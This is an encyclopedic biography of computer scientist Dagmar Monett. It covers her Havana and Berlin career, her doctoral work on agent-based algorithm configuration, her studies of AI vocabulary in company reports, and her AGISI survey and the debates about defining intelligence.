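# Dagmar Monett: computer scientist and AI professor at HWR Berlin

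## Who is Dagmar Monett, and what path led to the professorship in Berlin?

Dagmar Monett Díaz, known as Dagmar Monett, is a computer scientist who has been a professor at HWR Berlin, the Berlin School of Economics and Law (Hochschule für Wirtschaft und Recht Berlin), since 2010. She teaches artificial intelligence and software engineering. She also co-founded the AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI), a project on how to define intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. Monett publicly criticizes AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. In *Responsible Realism and Critical AI*, the abstract of a lecture at the University of Copenhagen, she wrote that this hype "fuels unrealistic narratives and expectations". With Guest, Suarez and fifteen others, she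 co-wrote *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*, a position piece on the industry's influence over universities. "Hype" is an accusation, and people dispute its use. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that more than 70 AI scientists wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, after she said that AI should approach human reasoning "next year", accusing her of promoting hype from technology companies.

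Much of the career record relies on Monett's own account. The fullest source is Monett's CV, dated 26 November 2023, followed by HWR Berlin's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Dagmar Monett Díaz*, which is available in German and English. The CV and the profile page agree on nearly everything. The published thesis also documents the doctorate, including its dates, examiners and sponsors.

### Havana, 1987–1999

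Monett studied at the University of Havana from 1987 to 1992. Sources describe her degree differently. Her CV lists a B.Sc. in "Mathematics Cybernetics", her German profile lists a diploma in mathematical cybernetics at the end of a computer science course, and HWR Berlin's English profile lists a B.Sc. in computer science. The CV is more detailed, and "mathematical cybernetics" also better fits her final thesis, *Expert System for the Parameter Estimation in Differential Equations* (title translated from Spanish), which involves both mathematics and computing.

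That title takes some unpacking, because the problem in it runs through the next thirteen years. A differential equation describes how fast something changes. Suppose, as an illustration, that a substance breaks down at a rate proportional to the amount left:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -kc, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c(t) = c_0 e^{-kt}$$

A chemist who knows the constant $k$ can predict the concentration at any time, but usually the chemist has only measured concentrations and must estimate $k$ from them. This is called parameter estimation, and it typically means choosing the $k$ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the curve and the measurements. If half the substance is gone after ten minutes, $k$ is about 0.069 per minute. Estimating one constant is easy, but real reactions often involve several coupled equations and several unknown constants. A method that only moves towards a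 smaller error can then get stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but far from the best. Judging by its title, the 1992 thesis applied an expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, to this kind of estimation.

In September 1992 Monett joined the Centre for Biomaterials in Havana as a research scientist and stayed for seven years. (Biomaterials are materials meant for contact with the living body, such as those in implants.) Her CV lists her topics there as parameter estimation, inverse problems and the mathematical modelling of chemical processes. Solving an inverse problem means reasoning from measured effects back to unknown causes, as with $k$ above. According to HWR Berlin, she headed the centre's computing department from 1996 to 1999.

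Monett's early prizes are recorded only in her CV. It lists a Distinguished Researcher Award from Havana University in 1993 and three prizes shared with co-authors. Two of these came in 1994, an annual prize from the ministry of higher education and a national prize from the Academy of Sciences. The third, in 1995, was the university's prize for the best result in applying computer science. In 1996, she attended a summer school in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, on a Spanish fellowship. She also spent a research semester that year at Simón Bolívar University in Caracas, where she taught programming in FORTRAN. The semester was funded by a travel grant from TWAS, an academy in Italy that supports science in developing countries.

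Alongside the job, she took a master's degree in computer science at Havana from 1995 to 1998. Judging by the title in Monett's CV, the thesis again dealt with chemistry, but instead of an expert system it applied evolutionary techniques and "intelligent agents" to mathematical models of chemical processes. Evolutionary techniques search for good answers by loosely imitating natural selection, and agents are programs that act on their own and exchange messages with other programs. Her doctorate would combine the two in a different way.

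### The move to Berlin and the doctorate

Monett writes in her thesis acknowledgements that she first visited Berlin in 1997. She has lived in Germany since 1999, according to *Prof. Dr. Dagmar Monett Díaz*, her biography on the German learning platform KI-Campus. Hans-Dieter Burkhard, who led the artificial intelligence group at Humboldt University, made her doctoral stay possible and supervised it.

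Several grants funded Monett's doctoral work. In April 2000 the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) awarded Monett a two-year "sandwich" scholarship, which is for doctoral students who divide their time between a home university and a German one. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation funded another year from October 2002, and a Berlin programme for women in research and teaching added three months from October 2003. A smaller grant in February 2003 covered a spring school on agent systems in Barcelona. These dates come from Monett's CV, and the thesis acknowledgements also name the DAAD, the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation and a women's support programme at Humboldt as the main sponsors. From April 2002 Monett also worked as a research assistant in Burkhard's laboratory, where one topic was socionics, which combines sociology and computer science.

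She submitted her thesis on 6 October 2004 and defended it on 25 February 2005. *Agent-Based Configuration of (Metaheuristic) Algorithms* (Monett Díaz, 2005) addresses a problem that anyone who had used evolutionary techniques on real chemistry would have met. Somebody has to set up the method before it can find anything.

A metaheuristic is a general search strategy for finding good solutions to problems too large to solve exactly. The genetic algorithm is the standard example. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones, and scores each. Better candidates get more chances to reproduce. The program cuts two of them at the same point and swaps the ends (crossover), then makes small random changes (mutation). It repeats this cycle many times, each time with the new population. In a chemical problem, each candidate would be a set of guesses for the unknown constants,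 and its score would be how closely the resulting curve follows the measurements.

Such an algorithm has settings for population size, mutation rate, crossover rate and number of generations. Too little mutation soon makes the population uniform, so it stops improving, perhaps at a poor answer, while too much makes the search hardly better than guessing. Values that work well for one problem may also work badly for the next. When Monett wrote, people usually adjusted the settings by hand or tried every combination, and both methods took time.

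An example with numbers that are not from the thesis shows how much time this can take. Four settings with five possible values each give 625 configurations. Because a genetic algorithm relies on chance, a single run of each would prove little. Ten runs of each make 6,250 runs, which would take more than four days at one minute per run. A fifth setting with five values would increase that to about three weeks.

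Monett Díaz's answer was a system named +CARPS (Multi-Agent System for Configuring Algorithms in Real Problem Solving), written in Java on JADE, an open-source platform for building software agents. There are two searches in it, one inside the other. The inner search is the metaheuristic, which looks for a solution to the user's problem. The outer search looks for settings that make the inner one work well, and six types of agent share the labour:

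- The *user mediator* collects the problem data and the choice of metaheuristic from the user.
- *Starting configuration builders* put together the first sets of values for the settings left open.
- An *instantiation strategy manager* supplies the rules for choosing those values.
- *Algorithm configurators* run the outer search and pick the next settings to try.
- *Algorithm solvers* run the metaheuristic with those settings and return the results.
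- A *solution manager* sorts what comes back and prepares it for the user.

The outer search uses random-restart hill climbing. A configurator starts with one configuration, has a solver test some of its neighbours (configurations that differ slightly from it), and moves to a better one if there is one. When no neighbour is better, it starts again from somewhere else. In the illustration above, a configuration has at most eight neighbours if each of the four settings may go one step up or down. Ten rounds from a single start would therefore test at most 81 configurations, which takes 810 runs, compared with 6,250 for the full grid. The search may miss the best configuration, which is why the restarts matter. The configurators also share promising results, so that a configurator in a poor region can continue from a better one.

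"Better" also needs a definition, since one configuration may give more accurate answers and another faster ones. The thesis includes a formal measure of a metaheuristic's "worth" that weights each criterion by importance. It also uses Pareto-optimal configurations, which no other configuration can beat on one criterion without doing worse on another. A user may therefore get a short list of defensible compromises instead of a single best configuration.

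Monett tested +CARPS on two kinds of metaheuristic. The first was a genetic algorithm that estimated kinetic parameters, the constants that govern reaction speed, in copolymerisation. This process joins different small molecules into one long chain and offers a way to influence the properties of biomaterials. The application came from the subject she had worked on in Havana. The second metaheuristic was an evolution strategy, a related method that the Berlin engineer Ingo Rechenberg had pioneered. Monett thanks Rechenberg for the chance to present the work to his group.

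The tests showed that +CARPS worked. Its agents found usable settings without supervision, and the genetic algorithm then delivered estimates for the copolymerisation constants. The results chapter mostly covers the effects of varying the system's own features, such as the number of neighbours, the weights, the proportion of configurator agents and the number of search trials. It doesn't compare +CARPS with a rival like F-Race, a method reviewed in the thesis that tests many configurations side by side and drops the weak ones early. This leaves open whether +CARPS did better than other methods. The system was also meant to spare people the tuning of an algorithm, but it had several settings of its own. In her summary, Monett modestly described the approach as a new and sensible alternative to existing ones, and said its main contribution was practical, a working and flexible tool. That seems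 about right. The underlying question has since grown into a research field, automatic algorithm configuration.

### Circuits, derivatives and the Berufsakademie

After her doctorate, Monett moved from computer science to Humboldt's mathematics institute. HWR Berlin dates this post from 2005, but her CV lists a start in January 2006, directly after her laboratory job ended in December 2005. The CV's date is preferable because the CV gives months throughout. She spent the first eight months in a postdoctoral position. From September 2006 to May 2008 she worked at Matheon, a Berlin research centre for applied mathematics with funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG), and from June 2008 to March 2010 she worked on another project at the institute.

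Monett developed software for the Matheon project, D7, which worked on numerically simulating integrated circuits for future generations of chips. Circuits lead to differential-algebraic equations (DAEs), an awkward type of system that mixes differential equations with algebraic ones. The voltage across a capacitor changes over time, which calls for a differential equation, while the currents that meet at a junction must add up to zero at every instant, which is an algebraic condition.

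How hard a DAE is to solve depends largely on its *index*, roughly the number of times one has to differentiate its equations to turn the whole into an ordinary system of differential equations. A small example:

$$x' = y, \qquad 0 = x - g(t)$$

The second equation fixes $x$ as $g(t)$. Differentiating once gives $y = g'(t)$, and differentiating again gives $y' = g''(t)$, so the index is 2. Even here, a small, rapid wobble in the input $g$ can cause a large error in $y$, because $y$ is the derivative of $g$. It helps to know the index before choosing a method of solution.

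To find the index of a differential-algebraic equation (DAE), a program needs accurate derivatives. Algorithmic differentiation obtains them by applying the chain rule to each elementary step of a computer program. The results are exact up to rounding, whereas changing the input slightly and measuring the change in the output gives only an approximation. Monett, Lamour and Griewank published a paper in 2008 on indexdet, a software library that uses algorithmic differentiation to determine the index of a DAE, and Lamour and Monett published a second paper on the method in 2009. This work was not AI research, and was closer to the differential equations of the 1992 thesis than to agents. Monett had not stopped working on agents, however, and in May 2010 had a paper with two co-authors at a workshop in Toronto on simulation tools for teaching multi-agent systems.

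In September 2003, more than a year before submitting her doctoral thesis, Monett took a second job as an adjunct lecturer at the Berufsakademie Berlin, a college that combined study with vocational training. She lists courses there on artificial intelligence, knowledge-based systems and current topics in computer science, plus a multidisciplinary laboratory. She held the adjunct post until July 2010, and in August HWR Berlin gave her a permanent position as professor of computer science in the department that had formerly been the Berufsakademie.

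HWR Berlin is a public university and, unlike Humboldt, a university of applied sciences. Teaching at this type of German university aims at professional practice, and professors generally spend more time in the classroom than their colleagues at research universities. Monett's department goes further in that direction by offering dual study, in which students alternate between university terms and paid work at a partner company. On its English pages, HWR Berlin has used the names "Cooperative Studies" and "Company-Linked Programmes" for it.

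## What does Monett teach and research at HWR Berlin?

HWR Berlin lists Monett's courses for dual-study bachelor's students as artificial intelligence, software engineering, agile techniques, and study skills. Agile techniques are ways of building software in short rounds, using feedback from each round to plan the next. Her AI teaching covers machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, and the two older subjects of her theses, knowledge-based systems and agents.

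She supervises theses every year, mostly bachelor's but also some master's and doctoral theses. In 2023 she and six co-editors published a 260-page volume of the best bachelor's theses from the 2019 cohort. Its title translates roughly as "On analysis tools, system architectures and reduced maintenance", which are fairly typical topics for students who also work at a company.

### Offices, and a date that is ten years out

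Monett has headed the computer science division of the dual-study department since April 2022, with a research semester the following winter. She is also academic co-director of a master's programme in Digital Transformation. HWR Berlin's profile page lists December 2010 as the start of that post, while her CV lists December 2020.

The CV's date of December 2020 is right, and the 2010 date is probably a typing error. HWR Berlin's April 2021 press release, *Neuer dualer Masterstudiengang Digitale Transformation*, announced the programme as new, with teaching to begin on 1 October 2021. A director who started in December 2020 would have had ten months to prepare it. In March 2021, Monett and the other director, Claudia Lemke, published a comparative study meant to inform the design of such a degree.

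The programme is for people with a degree and at least a year of work experience. It lasts four semesters, combines online study with days on campus, and has students work on problems from partner employers. Students can specialise in data science, AI and robotics, or cybersecurity. HWR Berlin's programme sheet *Digitale Transformation* (December 2024) lists 30 places per intake and a fee of 16,800 euros.

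Monett probably still held both posts in 2026, but the evidence is limited. The December 2024 sheet lists Lemke and Monett as the academic directors. New rules for the degree, HWR Berlin's *Studien- und Prüfungsordnung des Masterstudiengangs Digitale Transformation* (2026), came out in May 2026, so the programme continues, but that doesn't show who runs it. The profile page still listed both posts in August 2026, but it also still had the wrong date and a publication list that stops in 2023, so it can't have been revised thoroughly.

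According to her CV, Monett also co-founded d-cube, the Institute for Data-Driven Digital Transformation, in June 2020. She mentors at the Startup Incubator Berlin and sits on the board of the Berlin branch of the Hochschullehrerbund, an association of university teachers.

### The work with Claudia Lemke

Lemke works on business information systems at HWR Berlin and is by far Monett's most frequent co-author. They wrote 17 of the 35 publications on the university's list for 2018 to 2023 together. From October 2020 to September 2022, they also ran four consecutive half-year projects. The first was about the effect of digitalization and AI on jobs, the second about technology ownership, the third about an index of companies' progress with AI, and the fourth about what that index could offer higher education.

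Much of Lemke and Monett's joint writing is about digital ethics, or what people and organizations should do with data and software. In 2021, they developed a framework for education with two colleagues. Another chapter from that year, written with Mikoleit, discussed data-driven organizations, using AI ethics as an example, and an English version followed in 2023. Lemke and Monett also wrote about digital ethics in tourism in 2023 and in AI-based services in 2024. With Bloomfield, they proposed games for teaching ethical thinking about AI.

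The "AI-ware" idea is closer to Monett's own teaching. Monett and Lemke introduced it in 2021 at a workshop alongside the annual conference of the German Informatics Society, as a bridge between AI and software engineering that should lead to "responsible and sustainable intelligent artefacts". It is easy to see why one might want such a bridge. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary payroll program, and a tester can check the output against them. If a company trains a program on past job applications to rank new ones, nobody has written most of the rules, and the program's behaviour may change when someone retrains it on new data. The usual engineering habits of specifying, testing and maintaining still matter there, but they need adapting. (The example is an illustration and not Monett and Lemke's.)

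In 2022 Lemke and Monett extended AI-ware into a draft design framework for companies and described it as a *socio-technical system*, which includes the people and working routines around a technology as well as the technology itself. On this view, a company that buys an accurate model but gives nobody the job of questioning its output has built a bad system. The 2021 paper also named a "machinelearnization fallacy", the habit of equating AI with machine learning and treating it as the only technical answer to a company's operating problems. Monett teaches knowledge-based systems and agents, so she has an obvious reason to object to this habit, but the objection is sound because a firm that needs to apply forty known tax rules can write them down without machine learning.

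### Counting AI words in annual reports

Between October 2021 and March 2022, Monett and Lemke worked on the AI Readiness Index (AIRI), a method for evaluating the use of AI in the companies of the DAX 30, then Germany's leading share index. Companies like to look modern, so their publicity is a poor guide to what they do. *Narratives That Speak AI Lingua?* (2022) therefore uses annual reports, which are more formal and carry legal weight, as a first step towards such an index. Monett and Lemke wrote the paper with Liadan Anandarajah and Tom Brandherm, who were students at HWR Berlin.

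They wanted to know when the companies began to use AI terms, which terms they used, and whether the number grew. They collected every available DAX 30 report from 2010 to 2020, 312 in all. Twenty-seven companies contributed eleven reports each, while Covestro contributed six, Delivery Hero seven and Siemens Energy two. Then they compiled 330 search terms in German and English and sorted them into six categories. Many of the terms also have meanings unrelated to AI, as the last column shows.

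| Category | Number of terms | Example | Example with other common uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 39 | prediction | decide |
| AI synonyms | 41 | neural networks | model |
| Product AI | 63 | chatbot | agent |
| Business process AI | 96 | robotic process automation | cyber security |
| Data | 35 | text mining | data |
| Adjectives | 56 | autonomous | digital |

A program extracted the text from each PDF, split it into words and reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "predicted" and "predicts" both counted as "predict". It then counted the terms. On a laptop, extracting and searching the text took almost 8 hours, and processing the words took almost 22 more. The code is public.

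Use of the terms rose over the decade in all six categories. Processing terms were the most frequent, followed by data terms, and business process terms came last. Monett and colleagues suggest that the companies may have made little use of AI in their operations, or that the AI may have been part of larger business systems that nobody called "AI", but the counts don't show which explanation is right.

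One result looks wrong. According to the paper, from 2015 onwards the software company SAP used almost 100 times as many AI-related words as all the other companies together. But Daimler had the highest mean count for processing terms in 2019, at 120. If the other companies together had at least 120 hits that year, SAP would have needed around 12,000, nearly all of them outside processing terms, the most frequent category. A different comparison may have been intended.

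The paper is more careful about a dip in 2019. The industrial gas company Linde had a mean count of 20.5 processing terms in 2018, 1 in 2019 and 10.5 in 2020. Its 2018 and 2020 reports had 147 and 134 pages of text, but its 2019 report was only 28 pages in the style of a slide show. The count fell because there was less text to search, not because Linde had lost interest in AI. The choice of software also affected the counts. For the insurer Allianz, one PDF reader found no terms in the 2016 and 2017 reports, while another seemed to process the 2015 report poorly. Changing the language-processing library made almost no difference.

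The vocabulary is a more serious problem, because a report can use words like "data" or "decide" more often than last year's without having more to do with AI. The team checked one report by hand, Allianz's from 2019, and counted a term only where it referred to AI. AI synonyms then came first. The program had ranked them third, with 42 hits against 75 for processing terms and 50 for data terms. This was only one report, but the check changed the order of the categories, so the general finding that processing terms lead should be given little weight. The rise over time is more believable for AI synonyms than for the other categories, although their list also includes the ambiguous word "model".

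Monett and colleagues also compared the synonyms with Google search data. Both rose, and they followed a similar pattern until 2019. The researchers thought this might mean that companies' growing use of AI, or at least their reporting of it, was a by-product of public interest. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because almost anything that grew in the 2010s would have matched.

The study's stated purpose was to help close the gap between what companies write about AI and what they do with it. Measuring that gap also requires data on what companies do, such as a count of AI systems in use. The team planned to ask whether the terms corresponded to real projects, but left this and several other questions for later work. So the study is best read as a study of vocabulary, with a method that others can improve. In 2022 the team described reading terms in context as something machines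 "still cannot do effectively", but a current language model could do it for all 312 reports with little effort.

Anandarajah had already written with Monett about automation in *Will Robots Take all the Jobs? Not yet*, which appeared in November 2021 in the same conference series. The paper follows on from Monett and Lemke's project on jobs and their short 2020 piece on automation and the future of work. The conclusion in its title, "Not yet", predates the release of ChatGPT by a year and can't be applied to later systems.

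### Research on teaching

Students have co-authored other work with Monett, notably on the Intelligence Corpus, a collection of definitions of intelligence. She also researches teaching itself. In 2012 she worked on adding assessment and examination functions to Moodle, the university's online learning platform. She earned a Berlin certificate in university teaching in 2014, and that October began a half-year project on what she called the TAL model.

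The letters stand for teaching, applying and learning, and the project was about how the three affect one another in courses on agile software development. For example, a lecturer might explain how to plan two weeks of work, and student teams might then plan and carry out a small project, with most of them committing to far more than they can finish. The lecturer would then know what to cover in the next class, and the students would pay more attention because they had run into the problem themselves. Monett aimed to formalize this interplay and use it in class. The model suits the subject well because agile development also depends on trying something early and adjusting.

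Bot@HWR, an interdisciplinary project that ran in two stages from October 2016 to September 2017, aimed to expand robotics research at the university, according to the HWR Berlin biography on KI-Campus. In 2019, Monett and Wiesner published a paper on robots in the classroom, examining learning scenarios in terms of gender and diversity.

### Publications since 2023

Monett's work with Lemke continued into 2024 with the handbook chapter on AI-based services, which covers ethical issues and their effect on "value co-creation", the idea that a provider and a customer produce the value of a service together. The bibliography site csauthors.net, under *Dagmar Monett Díaz*, also lists a 2024 conference paper on a topic unlike the others there, a usability test of an app that helps horse owners assess their animals' health.

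Most of Monett's newer work is more combative. In *Deconstructing the AI Myth* (2024), she and Grigorescu called for radical changes in how people deal with prevailing stories about AI, especially in education. Monett and Paquet went further in *Against the Commodification of Education* (2025), arguing that schools and universities need not adopt AI at all. "Not using AI in education becomes an act of resistance", they wrote. In 2021 Monett had co-written an article with Lemke and Bloomfield whose German title referred to "opportunities for reforming education" through learning and teaching "with and about AI". She still teaches about AI, but she and Paquet reject teaching and learning with it.

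In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Open, Distance, and Digital Education*, Monett argues that John McCarthy, the computer scientist who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, chose it "without deeper consideration". McCarthy vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before but could never trace it. Monett also argues that people have since read many different meanings into the word "artificial", and that the label came to cover a jumble of methods and subfields.

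## What did Monett and Colin Lewis find when they tried to define intelligence?

Monett spent several years trying to define "intelligence" before she questioned the word "artificial". In 2017 she and Colin W. P. Lewis founded AGISI, and they asked people in dozens of countries how to define intelligence in humans and machines. They hoped to find one definition that the whole field could use, but people did not agree on one. *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018), their report on the first results, opens with the sentence "Intelligence remains ill-defined."

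### Lewis and AGISI

Lewis signed the survey's invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, as a member of AGISI with a doctorate in behavioural economics (the study of how people really make economic decisions) and data science. A Colin Lewis who works on the same subjects writes a newsletter, The One Percent Rule. This is very probably the same person, although the newsletter's introduction, *High Level*, doesn't mention AGISI or Monett. In it, Lewis reports co-founding and running a software company that went public, building an AI tutoring system, and advising governments and businesses on AI. Lewis also wants to make the case for "progress through techno-optimism", a view quite different from Monett's later writing.

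AGISI seems to have wound down in 2020. Monett's CV lists her as co-founder from 2017 to 2020. She still listed AGISI as an affiliation on a paper in November 2020, but the publication list on her HWR Berlin page, which runs to 2023, shows no joint work with Lewis after 2020.

### The survey

The idea for the survey came from a 2016 survey in which Michael Wollowski, Peter Norvig and others asked people who teach AI to define it and got starkly different answers. Lewis wrote in the invitation that the new survey should help create "a unified message on the goal and definition of AI" for the press, policymakers, investors and the public. Respondents could stay anonymous, or add their names and have their own definitions considered for the published results. Lewis also asked recipients to forward the invitation to anyone who might be interested.

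Monett and Lewis presented early results on a poster at a 2017 conference in Leeds on the philosophy of AI, and the three-page 2018 paper followed from it. Monett, Lampe and colleagues (2020) reported fuller numbers in *Intelligence Catalog-guided Tracking of the Evolution of (machine) Intelligence*, counting 567 participants from more than 57 countries and more than 15 fields, and over 343 definitions. They compared this with two well-known symposia on intelligence, held in 1921 and 1986, which had 39 contributors between them, all psychologists from the United States and Europe.

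The survey was much broader than what came before it, but its respondents were not necessarily representative of AI researchers. Nobody knows how many people ignored a forwarded invitation, and those who answered probably cared more than most about the question. The survey is therefore better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is among AI researchers.

Even with a better sample, a survey could only tell Monett and Lewis which definitions of intelligence people liked, not which one a researcher should build on. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people currently use a word, from working definitions, which propose how to use it for some purpose. Surveys are good at finding dictionary definitions. When people commonly counted whales as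 fish, a survey would have confirmed that usage, but zoologists still had good reasons to define fish in a way that left whales out.

### Do cognitive biases explain the disagreement?

In August 2019, Monett, Lewis and Luisa Hoge offered an explanation for the lack of consensus in a paper for a workshop in Macao, *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding*. The title is their thesis. They drew on the survey, in which respondents had both supplied definitions and commented on them. Cognitive biases, which behavioural economists study, are systematic errors in judgement, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears in a negotiation.

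The thesis is plausible, but it is a claim about causes, and comments are weak evidence for it. If a respondent rejects a definition of machine intelligence and writes that only living things can be intelligent, the comment could reflect either a prejudice in favour of living things or a considered view about what "intelligence" means. An experiment could do more to separate the two. Researchers could show the same definition to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that a famous psychologist wrote it and the other that an unknown programmer did. If the first group rated it much higher, the name must have influenced them, because nothing else differed.

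People without biases might also disagree. A neuroscientist who wants to understand the brain and an engineer who wants a useful robot have different reasons for defining intelligence, and they may choose different definitions that are both good. Biases probably account for some of the disagreement in the survey, but we can't tell from the comments how much.

### What makes a definition good?

In August 2020, Monett and Lewis published two conference papers under the title *Definitional Foundations for Intelligent Systems*. Part I covers quality criteria for definitions of intelligence, and Part II covers how to construct a definition, with examples. With these papers, they moved from asking which definitions people prefer to asking which ones are good.

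Wang had proposed an answer to that question the year before, in an article that Monett and Lewis edited. Wang took four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had needed a definition of probability in 1950 and wanted to justify his choice:

- *Similarity.* The definition should stay close to common usage. A normal human has to count as intelligent, but the definition can't depend on traits that only humans have, and it can't be so broad that everything qualifies.
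- *Exactness.* It should draw a clear line, or at least show how to determine the degree of intelligence. Defining intelligence through "mind" or "thinking" fails here, because those words are just as vague.
- *Fruitfulness.* It should give researchers a clear goal and guide their design decisions.
- *Simplicity.* It should pick out a few essential features from which others follow.

Wang's own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", makes a good test case. In a longer version, which Monett, Lampe and colleagues quote, an intelligent system has finite processing capacity, works in real time, is open to unexpected tasks and learns from experience. (The examples in the next three paragraphs are illustrations and not Wang's, except for the sorting program.)

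The definition does fairly well on similarity. People qualify because they always have to act without knowing everything or having thought of everything. A program that sorts a list doesn't qualify, because its programmer gave it a complete method and it never learns from the lists it sorts. This fits common usage, since hardly anyone would call such a program intelligent. A bacterium that adjusts to a new source of food is a harder case. It adapts and its resources are limited, so the short version of the definition may be too broad.

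Wang's definition is weakest on exactness. Suppose a company trains a language model and then releases it without any further training. The model can use what someone told it ten minutes ago in the same conversation, but its stored parameters don't change. Two careful readers of the definition could disagree about whether the model learns from experience, and both could defend their answers.

The definition is more useful to someone designing a system, because it implies that the system should be able to accept a task nobody planned for and have a usable answer when time runs out. Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", which Wang also quotes, is equally simple, but it gives a designer almost no guidance and doesn't specify which problems are hard or for whom.

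Wang admits that the criteria conflict and that researchers will weight them differently. Someone writing a benchmark, for example, would care most about exactness and might reject Wang's definition on that ground. The criteria can therefore rule out bad definitions without producing agreement on a good one. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) also started from Carnap's criteria, judged existing definitions too human-centred to compare people and AI fairly, and proposed a new one.

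### The debate in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*

Monett, Lewis and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University edited Wang's article for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2019. They then invited commentaries, which appeared with Wang's response in a 100-page special issue in 2020.

Wang's article explains why so many definitions compete. Each of them, in Wang's view, takes the human mind as a model but copies a different part of it. Wang describes a human $H$ and a computer $C$ by what they perceive ($P$), the internal states they go through ($S$) and what they do ($A$). Someone who wants to simulate the brain needs all three to match:

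$$P_C \approx P_H, \qquad S_C \approx S_H, \qquad A_C \approx A_H$$

Wang calls this "Structure-AI". Someone who only cares about behaviour can drop the middle condition, since a computer could act like a human while working quite differently inside. According to SciPod's summary of the article, other researchers define AI by the practical problems it solves, or by functions such as reasoning, planning and learning. For his own definition, Wang looks for a general principle instead. These goals can lead to very different systems. A faithful copy of a brain might be bad at arithmetic, while a pocket calculator is excellent at it without meaningfully resembling a brain.

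The most substantial disagreement in the commentaries is over whether results should count. Wang's definition is about how a system adapts under limits, and a system could satisfy it and still do most things badly. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that success at tasks should play "a slightly larger role", which would bring the definition closer to how people speak of clever animals and human experts. Wang's original article partly answers this with the example of sorting programs, which succeed at their tasks every time but which people don't call intelligent. But the example shows only that success isn't enough, and Crosby and Shevlin wanted it to count alongside adaptation. They have the better argument on this point, because if two systems adapt under the same limits and one solves far more problems, most people would call that one more intelligent.

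Other commentators objected to the scope of the definition. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, called Wang's article thoughtful, but noted that Wang was arguing for a particular definition together with his own research project, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). A definition that closely fits one researcher's project may exclude much of other researchers' work from the field. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that Wang had promised to define AI but defined only intelligence. That is a fair criticism of the title, though Wang had written near the start that the discussion would focus on "intelligence".

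Thórisson (2020), himself one of the editors, praised the definition as "highly compact" in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, but qualified "adaptation" as "discretionarily constrained". In November 2020 Monett, Lampe and colleagues called Wang's definition "widely accepted". It is well known, but four of the commentaries in their own project had just proposed to amend, broaden or replace it.

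### The Intelligence Catalog and the Intelligence Corpus

Monett also used the survey's many definitions and comments to study the vocabulary of intelligence. In 2019 she and Winkler extracted words for capabilities, such as "learn" and "reason", and compiled them into the Intelligence Catalog. Monett and colleagues then searched for these words in the titles, keywords or abstracts of 146,585 AI papers and in the full text of 9,879 papers from IJCAI, a leading AI conference. In the full texts, "adapt", "learn" and "predict" became more common over the years, while "act", "communicate", "perceive", "reason" and "think" became rarer. In 2021 Monett and five co-authors presented the Intelligence Corpus, which added annotations to the definitions.

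Monett and colleagues thought the words might have declined because of the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it. A simpler explanation is that the field's vocabulary changed as it moved towards machine learning. As with the annual reports, counting words without their context can't show which explanation is right, and the team named context as something to work on. The larger collection is also unbalanced, with more than three quarters of it coming from a single database, AITopics.

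### Does the field need an agreed definition?

Monett and Lewis's project assumed that the lack of an agreed definition does harm, and Monett later made this part of her case against AI hype. Wang describes the practical harms: people who mean different things by "AI" are unlikely to agree on how to build it, which tests to use or what counts as a milestone, and policymakers will struggle to judge what is coming. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) cite the 2018 survey among the evidence of disagreement, and argue that a common understanding of intelligence could help researchers work together across disciplines. They also conclude that current systems show "artificial achievement and expertise" more than intelligence, a judgement that requires a settled definition.

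The usual reply is that scientists can make progress without a definition. Andras Kornai, quoted in Emerj's *What is artificial intelligence*, pointed out that physicists have worked successfully on gravity even though they still don't fully understand it. The newsletter *Theories of Intelligence* discusses a similar argument, that someone who can't define flying can still see that a machine is doing it. *A Solution to the Hyper Complex* quotes a stronger view, that the lack of a precise definition "probably has helped the field to grow, blossom, and advance".

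The reply is right about research progress, because AI has advanced enormously since 2018 without an agreed definition of intelligence. Wang concedes much of this and says that research can't wait until everyone agrees. But Wang insists that each researcher has a working definition, whether or not they have written it down, and that a carefully chosen one is better than an accidental one. This claim is more convincing, though much weaker, than Monett and Lewis's original hope for a unified message.

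The analogy with flight is limited, because everyone can see whether an aeroplane is in the air, but two people can watch the same AI system solve the same problem and disagree about whether it is intelligent. This disagreement usually does no harm, but it matters when something depends on the answer, for instance if the terms of a contract between two companies change once one of them has built AGI. The companies then need a definition, though it only has to be one they both accept.

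In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a measurable definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* compares an AI system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability, each worth a tenth of the total score. This definition is more exact than Wang's, but the equal weights are a choice and have odd consequences. A system that could not store new long-term memories might still score 90%, although an adult with that condition would need constant care. Chen's complaint about human-centred definitions also applies, because an ability that no human has would earn no points.

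In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (February 2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who mean different things by it, and that researchers should pursue more specific goals rather than AGI. The two proposals can be combined, since a laboratory could use the ten scores to find its system's weaknesses without aiming for a perfect total.

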